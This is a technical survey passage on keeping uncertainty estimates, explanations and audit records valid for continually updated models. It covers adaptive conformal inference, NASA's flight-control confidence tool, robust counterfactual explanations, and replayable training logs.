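The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer whenever that score is among the lowest 90, which happens with probability 90%. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, though a poor model will tend to produce larger sets.

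The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the owners have only one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds how far coverage is likely to be from its target, given the past data. For independent data with a continuous score, the expected gap at step t is at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t. This bound is about 6 percentage points at step 100 and half a point at step 10,000.

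Drift breaks the ranking argument, because new scores may tend to be higher or lower than the old ones. An update also breaks it if the threshold comes from version A's scores and the new score comes from version B. Recalculating the 99 scores with version B solves the update problem, provided version B was not trained on those cases. If it was, their scores will tend to be too low. To keep the guarantee, the owners have to withhold some labelled cases from training, and a system that updates often may have few to spare.

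Limited drift causes only a limited loss of coverage. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the training of language models, bounds the loss by the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.05 can reduce coverage by at most 5 percentage points. The owners of a deployed system rarely know the distance.

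Coverage can also become too high. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of AI agents, set a threshold using short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8%, above the 90% target, so the system needlessly rejected work.

One remedy gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs have become more common. Gibbs and Candès note that this requires accurate weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and correct answers. Even when the weights are available, there may be too few relevant old cases. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the weighted method gave no usable answer on up to 76% of points under a moderate shift. The most dangerous shifts in that benchmark were those not visible in the inputs. When new cases have no labels, calibration can use the model's own predictions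 as labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive coverage bounds for this approach in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Their version reduced the loss of coverage on three image datasets but produced larger prediction sets.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès's own method, adaptive conformal inference, needs no estimate of the drift. It replaces the fixed α with a working error level αₜ and corrects it after every case:

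αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the level by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if the sets miss about one time in ten.

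For every possible sequence of data, the gap between the achieved and the target error rate after T steps satisfies

|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof has two parts. First, αₜ cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes every answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Second, adding up all the updates gives

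αₜ at the end − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses can never get far from αT. Dividing by γT gives the result.

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The first bound is wide for a target of 0.1, but most of that width allows for too few misses rather than too many. The working level starts at 0.1 and cannot drop below −0.005, so the total number of misses can exceed the target number by at most 21. After 1,000 steps, where the target is 100 misses, there are at most 121.

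The proof doesn't depend on the model. The scores and thresholds may come from a new version at every step, and an adversary may choose the data. The bound is therefore an update property that requires no restriction on the update rule. *CAS* (2026), on AI agents that search for information, uses the method because the agent's policy keeps changing and those changes shift the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility, refitting the forecasting model each day to the last 1,250 trading days. They show four stocks, picked from twelve because a fixed α clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed method lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% over two-year windows on all twelve stocks. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. The fixed method's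 coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed close to 90%.

### What the long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the standard one, because it covers only the average over the stream. The misses can all occur in a row. Suppose the alarm has an easy period with 800 consecutive hits, which raises αₜ from 0.1 to 0.5 and makes the sets much less cautious. Conditions then change and the next 89 sets all miss, bringing αₜ back to 0.1. If a model update caused the change, the new version was wrong on all of its first 89 readings, yet the error rate over the 889 steps is still 10%, which is the target.

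Misses can also concentrate in one group. If a tenth of readings come at night, the alarm could miss on 55% of night readings and 5% of the rest, and its overall miss rate would still be 10%.

The prediction sets also don't have to be informative. A method that outputs the set of all possible answers nine times, then an empty set, and repeats this cycle has 90% coverage on any sequence without using the inputs. The quality of the model and the score therefore matters as much as the guarantee. When Gibbs and Candès replaced their volatility score with one that did not adjust for the predicted size of the movements, local coverage swung much further from 90%.

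The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction. If nobody investigates when the alarm does not sound, errₜ is unknown for those readings. Gibbs and Candès left late and batched answers as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) addresses late answers by choosing a separate step size for each length of delay.

### Can a forecaster be calibrated against any sequence?

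Statisticians debated guarantees for arbitrary sequences long before conformal methods became popular. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the rules of Bayesian probability must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. That probability comes from the forecaster's own beliefs, which may be wrong. This raised the question of whether a forecasting rule could be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes.

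David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule can stay calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid's comment on the result gives a simple example in which an adversary knows the rule and can work out each forecast in advance. The adversary makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise, so the forecasts don't match how often the event happens.

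Adaptive conformal inference is deterministic, but Oakes's theorem doesn't rule it out because the method guarantees only an overall average. An average is easy to match on any sequence of days, for example by forecasting 100% after every day with an incident and 0% after every day without one. In the long run, the average forecast will match the incident rate. Calibration is harder because the frequencies have to match separately for each stated probability.

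In work published in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that the forecaster can get around the impossibility by randomising. The adversary may know the rule and the whole past but must fix the outcome before seeing the random draw. Foster published a simple version a year later, which restricts forecasts to a grid, such as multiples of 10%. For each allowed forecast p, the forecaster keeps a running total of the outcome minus p over the times they stated p. A positive total means p has been too low, and a negative total means it has been too high.

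The total at 0% cannot be negative and the total at 100% cannot be positive. So either some forecast has a total of zero, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. In the first case, the forecaster uses the forecast with the zero total. In the second, the forecaster picks between the two neighbours at random, giving more weight to the one whose total is closer to zero. With the right weights, the outcome cancels out of the main term in the expected growth of the squared totals, so the adversary's choice has little effect. The remaining calibration error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

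This result also weakens calibration as evidence of knowledge, since a forecaster can be calibrated without understanding anything about the events. Foster and Vohra's guarantee no longer applies if the owners see a displayed 90% and act in time to prevent the incident, because they are responding to the number after the random draw.

### Stronger guarantees

Randomisation can also guarantee coverage for separate groups. The method in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani and colleagues, 2022) chooses at random between neighbouring thresholds and achieves long-run coverage on any sequence for each group in a list, even when the groups overlap. This would have ruled out the alarm's 55% error rate at night if the owners had listed night as a group and enough nights had passed. The groups cannot shrink to single inputs, because a method that guarantees coverage at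 every input, for every distribution, must give uselessly large sets when inputs vary continuously, as Barber and colleagues have shown.

In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès address clusters in time by adjusting the step size automatically. They prove that over every time interval of a chosen length, the method's loss is nearly as low as that of the best fixed setting for that interval. This limits how long the method can lag behind a change but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in each interval.

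Intervals that adapt quickly to change can be wider than ordinary ones when nothing is changing. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked scores for AI agents, including when a new release of one came out. The adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and settled again over 48 hours, while fixed-width intervals lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than ordinary conformal ones.

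Gui and colleagues determined how much of this drawback is unavoidable. Even an ideal method that knows the data distribution and misses with a probability of exactly 10% each time is subject to chance. Over 10,000 cases, its number of misses has a standard deviation of 30 around the expected 1,000. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of its target however long it runs. It therefore has to correct for chance variation even if the data never drift, making sets larger after chance misses and smaller after chance hits.

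They consider rules that require the error rate after T steps to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. A larger β is stricter, and the constant-step method satisfies the rule with β = 1. They then count how often a method's hits and misses differ from those of an ideal method on stable data. Any method must learn the distribution, so this count grows at least as fast as √T. The rule doesn't change that minimum rate when β is at most 1/2, but raises it to T^β when β is larger.

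The method that achieves these rates runs ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to break the rule. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps does worse. At β = 1/2 its count grows like T^(3/4), which for 10,000 cases is 1,000, compared with 100 for the first method, ignoring constants. For an adaptive learner, the long-run rule holds however the model changes, but the analysis of stable data does not carry over directly because it assumes a fixed score, and an update normally changes the score.

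### NASA's confidence measure for networks that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA worked on the same problem for aircraft. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project added a neural network to the controls of a modified F-15. During flight, the network learned to correct differences between the motion the pilot commanded and the aircraft's actual motion, so that a damaged aircraft might stay controllable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the system, which flew with simulated failures in 2006.

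*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a tool, later known as the Confidence Tool, that calculates an error bar for the network's output. The tool uses the training history to calculate a probability distribution over the network's weights, and the spread in the weights gives a spread in the output. It assumes normally distributed errors, sets the error bar so that it should contain the true value with 95% probability, and recalculates it as the network learns.

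In a simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the band was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply when a canard (a small control surface ahead of the wing) failed, and narrowed again as the network adapted. Gupta and Schumann also simulated damage close to the limit of stability, where the band became very wide and the network's output oscillated widely. The width was a useful warning sign. But they did not report how often the true value fell inside the band, so the 95% depended on the statistical model and the assumption about errors. A conformal method would have corrected the width using observed misses, if the true value became known after each step.

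In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues suggested using the tool's output to switch learning on and off. They thought a modified version might also guarantee a maximum network error for certification. One clear weakness they named is that the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from a local optimum. A network stuck with poor weights can therefore still get a narrow band.

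There is less evidence from flight than from simulation. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) lists the tool as tested on the F-15 project and shows high confidence and small control errors after a simulated tail failure, but doesn't specify whether the data came from flight. *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications* (Soares and Burken, 2006) reports that predictions from the project's verification tools were similar to flight data. Tech Briefs describes separate confidence measures for the same aircraft, which were used to screen estimates of its aerodynamic properties before a learning network could use them. The screening relied mainly on the estimated variance of those estimates and on how strongly the aircraft had responded.

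In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe separate monitors that protected against bad commands by disconnecting the network and returning control to the conventional system. In one simulated fault, a fixed limit disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A new "floating limiter" held the aircraft to about 2.3 g under the same fault, without using any estimate of the network's confidence.

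*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) presents the Confidence Tool as a way to monitor a controller whose reliability nobody has been able to prove in advance. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified no adaptive flight control system for civilian airspace. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion for a system without a backup. A 95% band misses the true value one time in twenty even when all its assumptions hold. Most of those misses might be harmless, but the band can't show whether they are.

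## When does an explanation stay true after the model has been updated?

The owners of an alarm can learn from a well-calibrated probability how often the alarm is right, but not why it sounded this time. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do for its users, define an explanation by its effect on a person, while logicians define it by its relation to the model. The difference matters for models that keep learning, because an update can make an explanation false while leaving it as clear as before.

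*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from requirements engineering. The strictest requires that an explanation lead any typical member of a target group to understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to someone's understanding. The paper synthesizes them into its own definition, in which an explanation is information that helps a typical member of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal.

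A clear but false story could meet that definition, so they propose a stricter version in which the information must measurably help and be provably correct, meaning that it follows from proven models of the system and its context. They support the proposal with a short traffic-management case study rather than tests on people, and don't say how to measure the help.

They also distinguish when something happens from when someone explains it. In their example, Bob gives up on a coffee machine that doesn't respond to his order, and later learns from a message on his phone that it was cleaning itself. If the machine were an adaptive learner, an update might have replaced its model before the message arrived. A correct explanation would then have to describe the version that was running when Bob ordered, not the current one.

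### Sufficient and counterfactual explanations

Logic makes the correctness requirement precise. Let f be one version of a model, x an input, and S a set of its features. S is a *sufficient explanation* of the output f(x) if fixing those features at their values in x also fixes the output:

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x), for every possible input z,

and no smaller part of S does the same. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses flu from sneezing, headache, weight and age. If sneezing and headache guarantee the diagnosis at any weight and age, those two symptoms explain it.

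A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have to change to get a different output. It does this with a changed input x′, usually the one closest to the original that gives a different output. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) connect it to a set of features that can flip the output when they change and the rest stay fixed. If distance means the number of features changed, the smallest such set gives the closest counterfactual.

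The standard algorithm for sufficient explanations, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, releases one feature at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Release one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a verifier whether the output stays the same for all values of the released features.
4. If it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
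5. Go on to the next feature until none remain.

The features still fixed at the end form the explanation. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed while others were fixed is still needed after those others are freed. An output can have several sufficient explanations, and the order in which the algorithm tests features determines which one it finds. If the verifier returns "unknown", the feature stays fixed, so the explanation remains correct but may include unnecessary features.

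Both versions of the two-sensor alarm sound at (0.9, 0.4). In version A, letting x₂ vary lowers the score to 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 at worst, so the alarm still sounds. Letting x₁ vary as well could lower the score to −1.5, so x₁ stays fixed and the explanation is "x₁ is 0.9". In version B, letting only x₂ vary could lower the score to 1.08 − 1.5 = −0.42, and letting only x₁ vary could lower it to 0.72 − 1.5 = −0.78. Either change could silence the alarm, so the explanation needs both sensors.

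At (0.3, 0.2) both versions are silent. The advice "raise x₁ to 0.7" is a valid counterfactual for version A, which then scores 0.1. Version B scores −0.3 at the same point and stays silent until x₁ reaches 0.95.

### Same output, stale explanation

Neither output changed in the update, so a test that compares only outputs would not detect a problem. At (0.9, 0.9), the explanation for the alarm reverses completely, from the first sensor alone in version A to the second sensor alone in version B.

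A sufficient explanation is itself a small specification. "x₁ is 0.9" explains version A's alarm only because version A sounds the alarm at every reading with x₁ = 0.9. The owners' rule, an alarm whenever x₁ ≥ 0.8, implies this, so any update that keeps the rule keeps the guarantee. But the explanation might not stay minimal. If an update made the alarm sound at every reading, "x₁ is 0.9" would still guarantee an alarm but would no longer be a reason for it.

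The same thing happens with real data. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a test that splits an income dataset in half and trains a small decision tree on each half. For the same person, some counterfactual rules from the first tree no longer fully held for the second.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studies a fraud detector whose explanations rank the features of a transaction by importance. To test whether a ranking reflects what the detector does, Ozechi replaced the top five features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. Replacing the old detector's top five features still changed the scores of detectors retrained on later data, but consistently less than replacing the top five from fresh rankings. The gap did not widen over the four later periods. According to statistical tests, the mix of transactions had shifted but their relation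 to fraud had not, so explanations can lose accuracy even under this milder form of drift.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score for the stability of explanations, based on how much the importance of each feature changes between successive versions of a model. A low score is a useful sign that the basis for the model's predictions has changed. But requiring a high score would not keep explanations true, since an explanation that stayed the same from version A to version B would be false for one of them.

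Whether an outdated explanation does harm depends on its purpose. An explanation of why an alarm sounded last night remains true of the model version that was running then, but advice can fail because a later version will evaluate the result. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes a mortgage applicant who is turned down, makes the changes the lender recommended, and is turned down again because the lender has since retrained its model. Most research on explanations under model change is therefore about counterfactuals, which give this kind of advice.

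### Advice that holds for every nearby model

An explanation is *robust to model change* if it holds for every model within a stated distance of the current one. Jiang and colleagues measure this distance by how much the parameters differ. Let Δ be the set of models in which each parameter differs from its current value by at most δ. A counterfactual x′ for an input x is Δ-robust if every model in Δ gives x′ the desired output. A stricter definition also requires every model in Δ to keep the original output for x, since otherwise an update might make the advice unnecessary.

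Δ contains infinitely many models, so the method replaces each parameter with an interval and calculates the lowest score x′ could receive. If that score gives the desired output, the counterfactual passes. The calculation resembles bound propagation, but the parameters vary and the input stays fixed. For ReLU networks, Jiang and colleagues write this calculation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with an on/off variable for each unit, and pass it to a standard solver.

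For version A of the alarm, with two weights and a constant that can each move by δ (for δ up to 1), the lowest score is

2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 − δ(x₁ + x₂ + 1).

At (0.7, 0.2) the lowest score is 0.1 − 1.9δ, so "raise x₁ to 0.7" stays valid if each parameter changes by up to about 0.05. The stronger advice "raise x₁ to 0.75" stays valid for changes of up to 0.1. The actual update moved both weights by 0.8. With δ = 0.8 the lowest score is negative over the whole square, even at (1, 1), where it is −0.9. No advice is therefore guaranteed to work after every update of that size, although "raise x₁ to 0.95" happens to work for both A and B.

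Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about income, reoffending and credit, using small networks with two hidden layers. They trained each network on half of the data and used the other half to simulate data that arrived later. After retraining, only 22% to 63% of the advice from a standard method that finds the closest counterfactual still worked, depending on the dataset. Adding the interval check raised this to at least 99.8%. People would have to change more to follow the robust advice. On one home-credit dataset, the average distance to the counterfactual rose from 0.014 to 0.031.

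Those results used a δ found by trial, the smallest value at which all the advice for a separate set of cases survived retraining. On another credit dataset δ was 0.02, yet retraining on only a tenth of the new data moved the most-changed parameter by about 0.09. The advice still survived because the check allows for every parameter moving in the worst direction at once, which rarely happens in retraining. The proof covers only parameter changes up to δ, so the high survival rate is an experimental result.

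The check also slows generation. Generating 20 closest counterfactuals for the income data took about one second without it and 19 seconds with it. Another of their algorithms, which looks for the nearest training example that passes the check, needed 11 minutes for 20 cases on the home-credit data at the larger δ. Proving this kind of robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) also requires the advice to describe a plausible case, since a provably robust recommendation is useless if nobody can follow it.

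### Which updates a guarantee covers

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining from scratch can move the parameters arbitrarily far. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same four datasets. They then tested whether the resulting advice stayed valid under eight kinds of model change, including small parameter changes, retraining on resampled data and a new network architecture.

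Whether an explanation's advice stayed valid depended heavily on how the model changed. One method, APΔS, certifies its advice against random parameter changes of limited size. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its advice survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a different random starting point. The certificate was still correct, because it did not cover retraining. Small parameter changes were also the mildest kind in the benchmark, altering 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data.

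Allowing larger parameter changes doesn't solve the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba used independently trained networks to set APΔS's limit, the limit rose from below 0.01 to between 0.6 and 1.0, and the method found no advice for any of the 30 requests. The alarm had the same problem at δ = 0.8. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different parameters, so the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much an update changes a model's behaviour.

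Some methods did give advice that usually stayed valid after the model changed. At least 95% of the advice from Jiang and colleagues' nearest-example algorithm stayed valid under every kind of change, though its certificates covered only changes of 0.005 per parameter. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this result to how they retrained the models and warn that other ways of retraining could give worse results. RobX moves its advice toward training examples where the model's output is stable, and at least 99.4% of its advice stayed valid. On the home-credit data, only 52% of an ordinary method's advice stayed valid, but RobX's advice was more than twice as far from the person's starting point.

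Other methods describe possible future models by their predictions. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a group of plausible models and requires the average probability they give the desired answer to reach a set minimum. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require high confidence in the desired answer and little variation in the predictions, and derive probabilistic guarantees from Bayesian principles. Such guarantees depend on the assumption that the next update will resemble the models considered. Owners who control the update rule could enforce this assumption by rejecting any update that leaves the permitted set.

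All of these methods prepare for a single change, but an adaptive learner may change many times before anyone acts on its advice. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested advice on models that kept learning from artificial data streams with gradual drift, and even advice from RobX became outdated. They propose a repair method that checks, after every ten new examples, whether the current model still gives the desired answer with at least 60% probability. If not, the method moves the advice a small step toward that answer, while also pulling it back toward the person's original situation. After 2,000 examples, about 99% of the repaired advice was valid.

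Revised advice works for an applicant who has not acted yet, but it does little for one who has already spent six months following the original advice. The lender could protect that second applicant by promising to apply the old model until a stated date. To do this, the lender would have to keep the old model but would not need to predict anything about the new one.

### Explaining the change itself

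Owners may also want an explanation of the update. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) proposes comparing the old and new models' counterfactuals at the same point. At (0.3, 0.2), where neither version raises the alarm, the smallest change that triggers version A is raising x₁ by 0.35, while for version B it is raising x₂ by 0.43. The comparison shows that the alarm now relies more on its second sensor, which might have led the owners to check their rule about the first. *Delta-Audit* (2025) similarly compares how much each model relies on each feature, and checks whether the difference fits the change in outputs.

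A system that updates after every example has too many versions to compare in pairs. Permutation importance measures how much a model's errors increase when the values of one feature are shuffled among the cases. In *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) update an estimate of this measure as data arrive, and they prove guarantees on how closely it approximates the true value. The estimate draws on the recent past, so just after a large update it still partly describes the old version of the model.

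Drift is a change in the data, so it needs a different kind of explanation. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) explains drift by explaining a model. As *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) describes the approach, one trains a model to predict when a data point was collected, then applies an ordinary explanation method to that model. Suppose the alarm's second sensor, which has never read zero, fails in June and reads zero from then on. A model that separates earlier readings from later ones could use the rule "x₂ is 0", which points directly to the fault. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) instead tracks how the advice for whole groups of cases changes over time. This can distinguish a shift in the inputs from a change in their correct labels.

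*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) argues that a drift explanation cannot be formally defined, partly because "explaining" covers many different things. The approach of Hinder and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty, because "x₂ is 0" can be a provably sufficient explanation of the model that predicts the date. Whether it captures what matters about the drift is still a judgement. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that most methods still assume a fixed model and fixed data, and that attempts to go further mostly rerun those methods at intervals or are preliminary.

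### The cost of recomputing explanations

The simplest response to a stale explanation is to compute a new one for the updated model. Computing a sufficient explanation takes one verifier call per feature. Gomes and colleagues reduce the time this takes by trying quick interval bounds first and calling an exact solver only if the bounds are too loose. For 20 images of handwritten digits and a network with six layers of eight units, the total time fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, which is still about two minutes per image for a tiny network. On some of the smallest networks, the extra step made the method slower.

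Releasing many features at once would be faster, but they must be checked together. If an alarm sounds when either of two sensors reads high, and both do, either reading can be released safely but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds on the network's output to limit how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead. These limits can be added together, so FAME releases a batch of features whose combined limit is smaller than the lead, recalculates the bounds, and repeats.

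The table compares VERIX+, the leading earlier method, with a combination in which FAME carries out most of the procedure and VERIX+ completes it. Size is the average number of features in an explanation.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
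| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

On the last network, FAME alone reached the same average of 322 features in 7.4 seconds. But without the final step, its explanations are minimal only relative to its own loose bounds, and an exact verifier might remove more features. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network that exact methods cannot handle. All these guarantees cover only small changes to the released features, up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, so they are narrower than the definition of a sufficient explanation suggests.

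Complexity theory suggests that better engineering is unlikely to make some explanations fast to compute. Bassan and colleagues note that finding the *smallest* sufficient explanation of a single output is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are usually considered easy to interpret, and harder still for neural networks. The one-at-a-time algorithm avoids part of this problem by finding a set from which nothing can be removed, even if a smaller set exists.

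Bassan and colleagues' own results concern a looser definition, which requires the output to stay the same only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This makes explanations of single outputs harder to compute. Releasing one feature can lower the probability and releasing another can raise it again, so the one-at-a-time algorithm may stop too early. For explanations of a model's overall behaviour, which average this probability over all inputs, they prove that releasing more features never raises the average. A greedy algorithm therefore works, and it runs in polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, provided a fixed dataset represents the inputs. The owners of an adaptive learner could rerun it after many updates to see which features matter overall, but it would not explain a single output, such as last night's alarm.

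### When a correct explanation doesn't help

A digit image in these experiments has 784 pixels, and a person can't follow an explanation that lists 224 of them. Bassan and colleagues report that strict logical explanations are commonly criticized on these grounds, since they have to hold for every conceivable input and can therefore grow so large that they explain very little.

The probabilistic definition gives shorter explanations, but they can also become false when the distribution of inputs changes, even if the model does not. Under version B, "x₁ is 0.9" does not guarantee an alarm at (0.9, 0.4). If x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, the alarm sounds in 77% of cases with x₁ = 0.9, and the owners might accept that as a good enough reason. If the second sensor then fails and always reads zero, the figure drops from 77% to zero.

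Shorter explanations can also stop being true after smaller updates. For version A, "x₁ is 0.9" guarantees an alarm as long as no parameter moves by more than about 0.16. Adding "x₂ is 0.4" raises that limit to 0.30, and the longer explanation remains true under version B. Adding features makes an explanation last longer, but one that lists every feature only repeats the input.

An explanation can also be too low-level, since even a short list of pixels may mean nothing to the reader. Some evidence suggests that logical explanations help when the features are meaningful. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted a model's behaviour better from rule-like conditions than from importance scores. FAME's evaluation measured size and running time, which don't show whether anyone understood the result.

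Leue and colleagues' stricter definition requires an explanation to be correct and to help people measurably. For a model that keeps learning, these requirements need checking on different schedules, because a verifier can recheck correctness after every update but nobody can run a user study that often. The owners could test an explanation format on people once, such as a sentence naming a single sensor, and have the verifier check the content for each version of the model. This arrangement would fail at (0.9, 0.4) after the update from A to B, because the new explanation needs two sensors and the study tested sentences naming only one.

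## What does transparency require of a changing model, and can it be checked?

An explanation gives a reason for an output, whereas transparency concerns what people can find out about a system, its data and its changes, who can find it out, and whether the information is true. A system's owner can provide one without the other. For example, publishing every weight of a large network discloses a lot of information but explains very little about its outputs. An owner can also correctly explain why a model raised an alarm last night without disclosing that the model changed this morning.

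Habibullah and colleagues define transparency as the extent to which a user can infer why a system made a decision, which is nearly the same as explainability. Two of their other terms are more useful for a changing model. Traceability is the ability to follow pieces of work through development, and reproducibility means that rerunning an algorithm on the same data gives the same or similar results.

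### Definitions of transparency

Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes between understanding a whole model, its parts and its training. People understand the whole if they can work through its calculation in a reasonable time, and the parts if each input and parameter has a meaning. The two-sensor alarm passes both tests in every version, but what people learned about version A is out of date once version B takes over. Someone who used A's formula to predict B's output would be wrong on 21% of readings spread evenly over the square. Understanding of the training lasts longer because the perceptron rule doesn't change between versions.

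IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems, defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training, and the higher levels require a system that can answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" When a model is updated, the manual for the previous version becomes inaccurate. A system that answers from its current parameters stays up to date, but it needs its old parameters to explain an alarm it raised before the update.

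In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed measuring an input's influence on a decision by replacing the input with a random draw from its usual distribution and recording how often the output changes. At (0.9, 0.4), with readings spread evenly, replacing x₂ never changes version A's output but changes version B's 23% of the time. Drift in the inputs can change these figures even when the model isn't updated, so anyone publishing an influence figure has to state both the model version and the input distribution.

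None of these definitions gives an outsider a way to check that what the owner discloses is true.

### A minimum record

An outsider must be able to repeat a past decision to check the owner's account of it. If the owner keeps a copy of every version of the model, the outsider needs only the input, the output and the version in use at the time. To check where that version came from, the outsider also needs the data, the update rule, the order in which the rule used the data, and any random numbers it used. The table shows what goes wrong for the alarm when one entry is missing.

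| Missing entry | What the outsider cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Version | Whether the alarm should have sounded at (0.8, 0), where A sounds and B is silent |
| Data | Whether real mistakes led to version B |
| Update rule | Which weights the batch produces: with a multiple of 1 instead of 2, the new alarm sounds at (0.9, 0.1), where B is silent |
| Order | Which versions existed along the way, and sometimes which one came last |
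| Randomness | The order, if the system shuffles its examples |

Suppose the alarm updates after each example instead of after a batch. The order of the examples then affects how it behaves between updates. If it learns from the missed incident at (0.3, 0.7) first, the intermediate version sounds at every possible reading. If it learns from the false alarm at (0.7, 0.3) first, it never sounds until the next update. Both orders end at version B, so a record of only the first and last versions would omit a period in which the alarm was useless.

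Adding a third example, a quiet reading at (0.2, 0.2) that version A handles correctly, can also change the final version. Five of the six possible orders still end at version B. But if the quiet reading comes after the missed incident and before the false alarm, it triggers an extra correction, and the final weights are 0.8 and 1.4 with a constant of −3.5. With these values, the alarm stays silent even when both sensors are at their maximum.

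For a language-model agent, the record has to include every change to its stored memory. Saving every version of a large model can take too much storage. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes, so an owner who updates often may save only occasional copies and rebuild the versions in between from the record's other entries. Legal duties to document planned changes don't replace this record of what actually happened.

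### Replaying the log

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar record as evidence that someone trained a model. During training, the owner regularly logs the model's weights, along with the examples used, signatures of the data, and settings such as the step size. A verifier starts from one set of logged weights, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the next logged set. The two rarely match exactly because of small numerical differences between computers, so the verifier accepts any result within a chosen distance of the logged weights.

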